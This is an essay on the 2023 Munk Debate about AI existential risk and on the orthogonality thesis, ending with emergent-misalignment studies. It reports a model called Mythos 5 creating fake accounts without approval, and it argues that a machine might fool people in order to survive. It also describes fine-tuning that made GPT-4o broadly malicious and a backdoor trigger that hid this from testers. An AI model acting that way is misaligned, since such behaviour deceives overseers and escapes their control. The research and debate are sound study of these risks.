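Mitchell returned to the Munk Debates on 22 June 2023, this time on stage in Toronto, to oppose the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued alongside her. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, spoke in favour.

According to a summary of the video *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell used her opening statement to criticize what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, the idea that a machine might surpass people at everything and still have no common sense. Such a machine, she said, would have to understand why people want to fix climate change and that they would like to avoid extinction. She argued that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions, and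 that giving unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked that insight would make no sense.

That last argument is about what people would choose to do, and it doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. It has held up less well than the rest. Companies now sell AI agents that act for long periods without supervision, and AISI itself gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests.

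LeCun reached Mitchell's conclusion from a premise that conflicts with hers. Before the debate, he told its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, in an interview for The Hub that people want to dominate because they evolved as a hierarchical social species. He said the desire has nothing to do with intelligence and that orangutans lack it. Engineers could therefore, in his view, build superhuman machines that were subservient and had "no desire for domination whatsoever". But if drives and intelligence are that separate, engineers can also give a very intelligent machine bad drives, by mistake or on purpose. LeCun thought they would not build a machine they could not make safe.

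Bengio told Griffiths that a machine would not need a human drive for power to become dangerous. He appealed to instrumental convergence, and thought that a machine trying to survive and control its surroundings might please or fool people to achieve those goals. Fooling people requires understanding them fairly well, so on his account better understanding could make the danger worse. Tegmark compared the risk to humans driving other species extinct, often as a by-product of some other aim, such as cutting down rainforest for money. People may clear a forest even when they know what the animals in it need.

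In her own interview with Griffiths, Mitchell talked less about what a superintelligent machine would understand than about what existing machines lacked. She said that current systems had no agency or desires and that "they don't want anything". She objected to press reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. When she looked into the story, she found that a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in. Her correction was useful in 2023, but Mythos 5 set up its fake accounts without anybody's approval, whether or not we describe it as wanting to.

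Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% disagreed, while 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three points against the motion, which made Mitchell and LeCun the winners but left a clear majority in favour of it. The voting system failed at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email, so a shift this small may only reflect who replied.

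## Whether intelligence limits the goals a machine can have

### Three claims under one name

Mitchell's third premise was that a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its mind, so nobody could simply insert them. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, about which she said in her 2021 interview with Harris, "I just don't believe that at all".

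People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and how much Mitchell was rejecting depends on which one is meant. The most modest is that a highly intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible. Arbital's article *Orthogonality Thesis*, which defends the idea, imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could too. The article makes this claim about the whole range of possible designs, not about every way of building a machine.

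In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue against what they call the strong form of the thesis, that any goal can accompany any level of intelligence in every environment. In one of their examples, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that rewarding her afterward would not serve the machine's goals, so she treats it badly. If the machine could visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise counted heavily against it, Alice would trust it, and it would do better even by its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect such changes to depend on how intelligent the machine is. This is not very reassuring, because they also think that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to bargain and would keep its goals.

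The third claim, about likelihood, is that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, so the ways people build AI could produce practically any goal, and most goals would be bad for us. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for sliding from the first claim to this one. In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, although most respondents to a differently worded poll took it as a claim about what is theoretically possible. The post notes that friendly motives might be common because nearly every developer wants them.

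| Claim | Does Mitchell deny it? | Does the case for risk need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A very intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible | Yes, but she offers little evidence against bare possibility | Only for some harmful goals |
| Any goal is compatible with intelligence in every environment | Yes, by implication | No |
| The ways we build AI make almost any goal likely | Yes, and most of her argument bears on this | No, a substantial chance of a harmful goal is enough |

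Russell therefore doesn't need all of Bostrom's thesis, since he doesn't have to defend the idea of a machine that pursues paperclips or any other bizarre goal. But he does have to show that real methods of building AI could well go wrong, and the thesis shows only that a bad mind is possible.

### Whether a machine would think better of its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon challenge the logic of the case for AI risk, without citing Mitchell. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, a greater degree of what people have, but instrumental intelligence in the second, as in Russell's definition.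 An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through, so they ask whether the argument would work with either meaning used in both premises.

The second premise is doubtful if the machine has general intelligence. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to doubt that this was worthwhile, and it is hard to see why a mind superior to ours in every field could not do the same.

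The first premise is doubtful if intelligence means instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, and they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++, which realises that it cannot win if somebody turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They argue that a program able to think about such things outside the game should also be able to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to assume that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

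This is a more precise version of Mitchell's complaint about a machine with superhuman wisdom and no common sense. But they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that a general superintelligence would be the cause.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied that same year. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and probably sometimes would, but he doubts that it would change it. Suppose a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead:

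1. To choose between the two goals, it needs a standard for comparing them.
2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. Switching to ecosystems would lead to fewer paperclips.
4. It therefore keeps the goal it has.

Häggström allows for exceptions in which a machine would change its goal because it has to bargain. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy a paperclip-making machine, along with paperclips, unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

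He answers the example of AlphaGo+++ in the same way. The program could consider the statement that killing all humans has "negative utility". If utility means the number of Go games it wins, the statement is false, and intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements. If utility means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program can accept the statement and still kill all humans, because its only goal is to win at Go.

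Häggström sees one way for Müller and Cannon to escape this argument. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make it act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgment to motivation. Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe, because, as Häggström notes, the true morality might favour converting us into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

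His reply is convincing for a machine that has one clear final goal and consults it before every decision. He admits that assuming such a machine is somewhat circular, since part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, also challenges this assumption, arguing that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly and that some of an agent's values shift as its thinking improves. That seems true of people, who often could not name a final goal.

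One could also settle the matter by definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that the word "intelligence" evaluates as well as describes. On that view, one may refuse to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent. Arbital replies that the machine would be just as powerful whatever we called it. Flint raised the same objection to Mitchell's use of the word.

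### Goals that develop

Mitchell claims that no generally intelligent machine would start out with making paperclips as its only goal, because it would acquire values as it became intelligent. She does not appeal to moral truth or expect a paperclip maximizer to reason its way to a better goal. Häggström's argument begins with a machine that is already superintelligent and whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it does not address her claim.

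Dung says a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Mitchell holds nearly this view. Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's related 2020 suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton's evidence included the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies, much as Byrnes did, that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This is a good reply to anyone who infers good goals from moral skill. It is weaker against Mitchell, who thinks moral motivation is part of how the skill develops, but she needs evidence that a machine could not learn the skill in some other way.

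In December 2022 Mitchell discussed the thesis by name in an essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She accepts that machines often misinterpret what people want. For example, one programmer connected his Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised front-bumper collisions, and the Roomba began driving backwards. But she rejects the step from such cases to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which she thinks assumes that people could "insert" any goal into a superintelligent machine. She takes the thesis to mean that the machine would become superintelligent with no goals of its own and wait for people to supply some. She disagrees, repeating the op-ed's view that goals would "have to develop, like ours".

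The main objection to this is that much of the danger arises because nobody knows how to insert a goal into a machine. Engineers currently train a system on examples and rewards and cannot be sure what goals it ends up with. Even if they could give it exactly the goal they had in mind, they would still face Russell's King Midas problem of choosing the right one. Arbital's article concludes that people may try to build a nice AI and fail, and that the AI will not then decide to be nice of its own accord.

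Mitchell had some reason to write about insertion, since Russell used the word in the warning her op-ed quotes. Her alternative was to raise machines like children, which she told Harris takes "the right kind of architecture and the right kind of learning environment". This concedes a good deal, because an engineer could get either one wrong. Harris suggested that "raised improperly" might be another way of saying "aligned improperly".

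The comparison also understates the engineers' task. Parents do not have to design a child's capacity for affection or shame, because evolution has mostly supplied it. Before any upbringing could work on a machine, engineers would have to build in an equivalent capacity or find that training had produced one.

### Values from evolution and from text

Francis Heylighen, who studies evolution and complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a fuller case for the link between intelligence and values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), he argues that natural selection shaped knowledge and values together because both helped organisms survive. For example, an animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out before any poison can kill it. The taste is both a judgment that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would do harm.

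He argues that an agent also uses values to decide what deserves its attention, and that without them it would face more possibilities than it could ever examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows 30<sup>60</sup> (roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. On this account, a machine that judged every possible step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never become a threat to anyone.

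Heylighen writes that language models avoid the problem because they produce plausible continuations of text, and what counts as plausible reflects the values of the people who wrote the text they were trained on. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

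Chess is an awkward example for this argument. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, has the single crude goal of winning. It plays far better than any person without examining every possible sequence of moves, because it has learned from games against itself which positions tend to lead to a win. A machine certainly needs a sense of what is relevant, but perhaps only of what is relevant to its goal, which need not include any concern for people.

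Dung makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general. In this method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its programmers specify. Engineers can train a system to become very good at maximising almost any reward, including a senseless one. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing the game as intended.

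Heylighen can answer that a game is a closed world with a clear score. Dung himself leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of difficult real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on. If it could not, great ability would limit a system's goals to some extent, and Mitchell would be partly right. But nobody has shown that those limits would exclude goals dangerous to people.

Heylighen's view also offers Mitchell doubtful support. He thinks language models acquired human values from text, without an upbringing, and have no drives of their own. She expected a generally intelligent machine to have both an upbringing and considerable autonomy. He accepts that a model may act unethically to help its user, and he wants safeguards against that. But his claim that models give ethical answers by default is about particular models after particular training, and researchers can test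 how easily further training changes that default.

### What happens when researchers change a model's training

Jan Betley and colleagues did so in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended the work in *Nature* the next year. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues report that this narrow training caused a broad range of worrying behaviour unrelated to code.

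The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to a Japanese-language summary of the paper by Nature Asia. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its philosophical thoughts, its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. It sometimes gave harmful or violent advice in reply to other questions.

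The team also tried fine-tuning on secure code, and on insecure code that the user in the examples had requested for a computer security class. Neither had this effect, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that an assistant who adds flaws to somebody's program without being asked looks malicious, and the model learned to be malicious as well as to write flawed code.

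In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, and notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog's summary of other researchers' work on the models' internals, reports that different rounds of fine-tuning led to the same internal representation of general misalignment. Becoming bad in general fitted the training examples better than becoming bad only at the narrow task, and was more robust to disturbance.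 AI safety experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict the original result. Betley and colleagues say many aspects of the effect remain unresolved.

These results support Bostrom in one respect. A narrow course of training made the model's apparent values much worse, but it could still write code, discuss philosophy and give advice. If its intelligence had depended on decent values, it should have become much less capable, and there is no sign of that in its answers. The trigger experiment is the clearest evidence, because the same network gave malicious answers with the trigger and acceptable ones without it. Mitchell could reply that GPT-4o had no general intelligence to lose and that its "values" were only habits of speech, but she would then need another reason to expect a more capable system to be different.

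The same results also count against the idea that a trainer can set goals one by one. The researchers trained a model in one bad habit and got something more like a bad character, with answers that favored domination and cruelty even though the training examples contained neither. This is close to what Mitchell meant when she wrote that the attributes of a mind "can't easily be separated". It also fits Heylighen's view that models take their values from human writing, where people who sabotage others in one way tend to be unpleasant in other ways too. He thinks such text will mostly teach a model good values, because authors write what their readers find morally acceptable. But novels, histories and news reports also contain many villains, so a model that learns from them to predict what kind people would say usually learns to predict what cruel people would say too.

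Häggström mentions a possibility, suggested to him by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that falls between Bostrom's thesis and the hope that every intelligent machine will become good. A machine that revises its goals might settle into one of a limited number of patterns, depending on where it started. This possibility concerns superintelligence, and a fine-tuned chatbot is at best a rough analogy. But if training on human text works in a similar way, it would be unlikely to produce a machine that cares only about paperclips, and much more likely to produce one with recognisably human vices.
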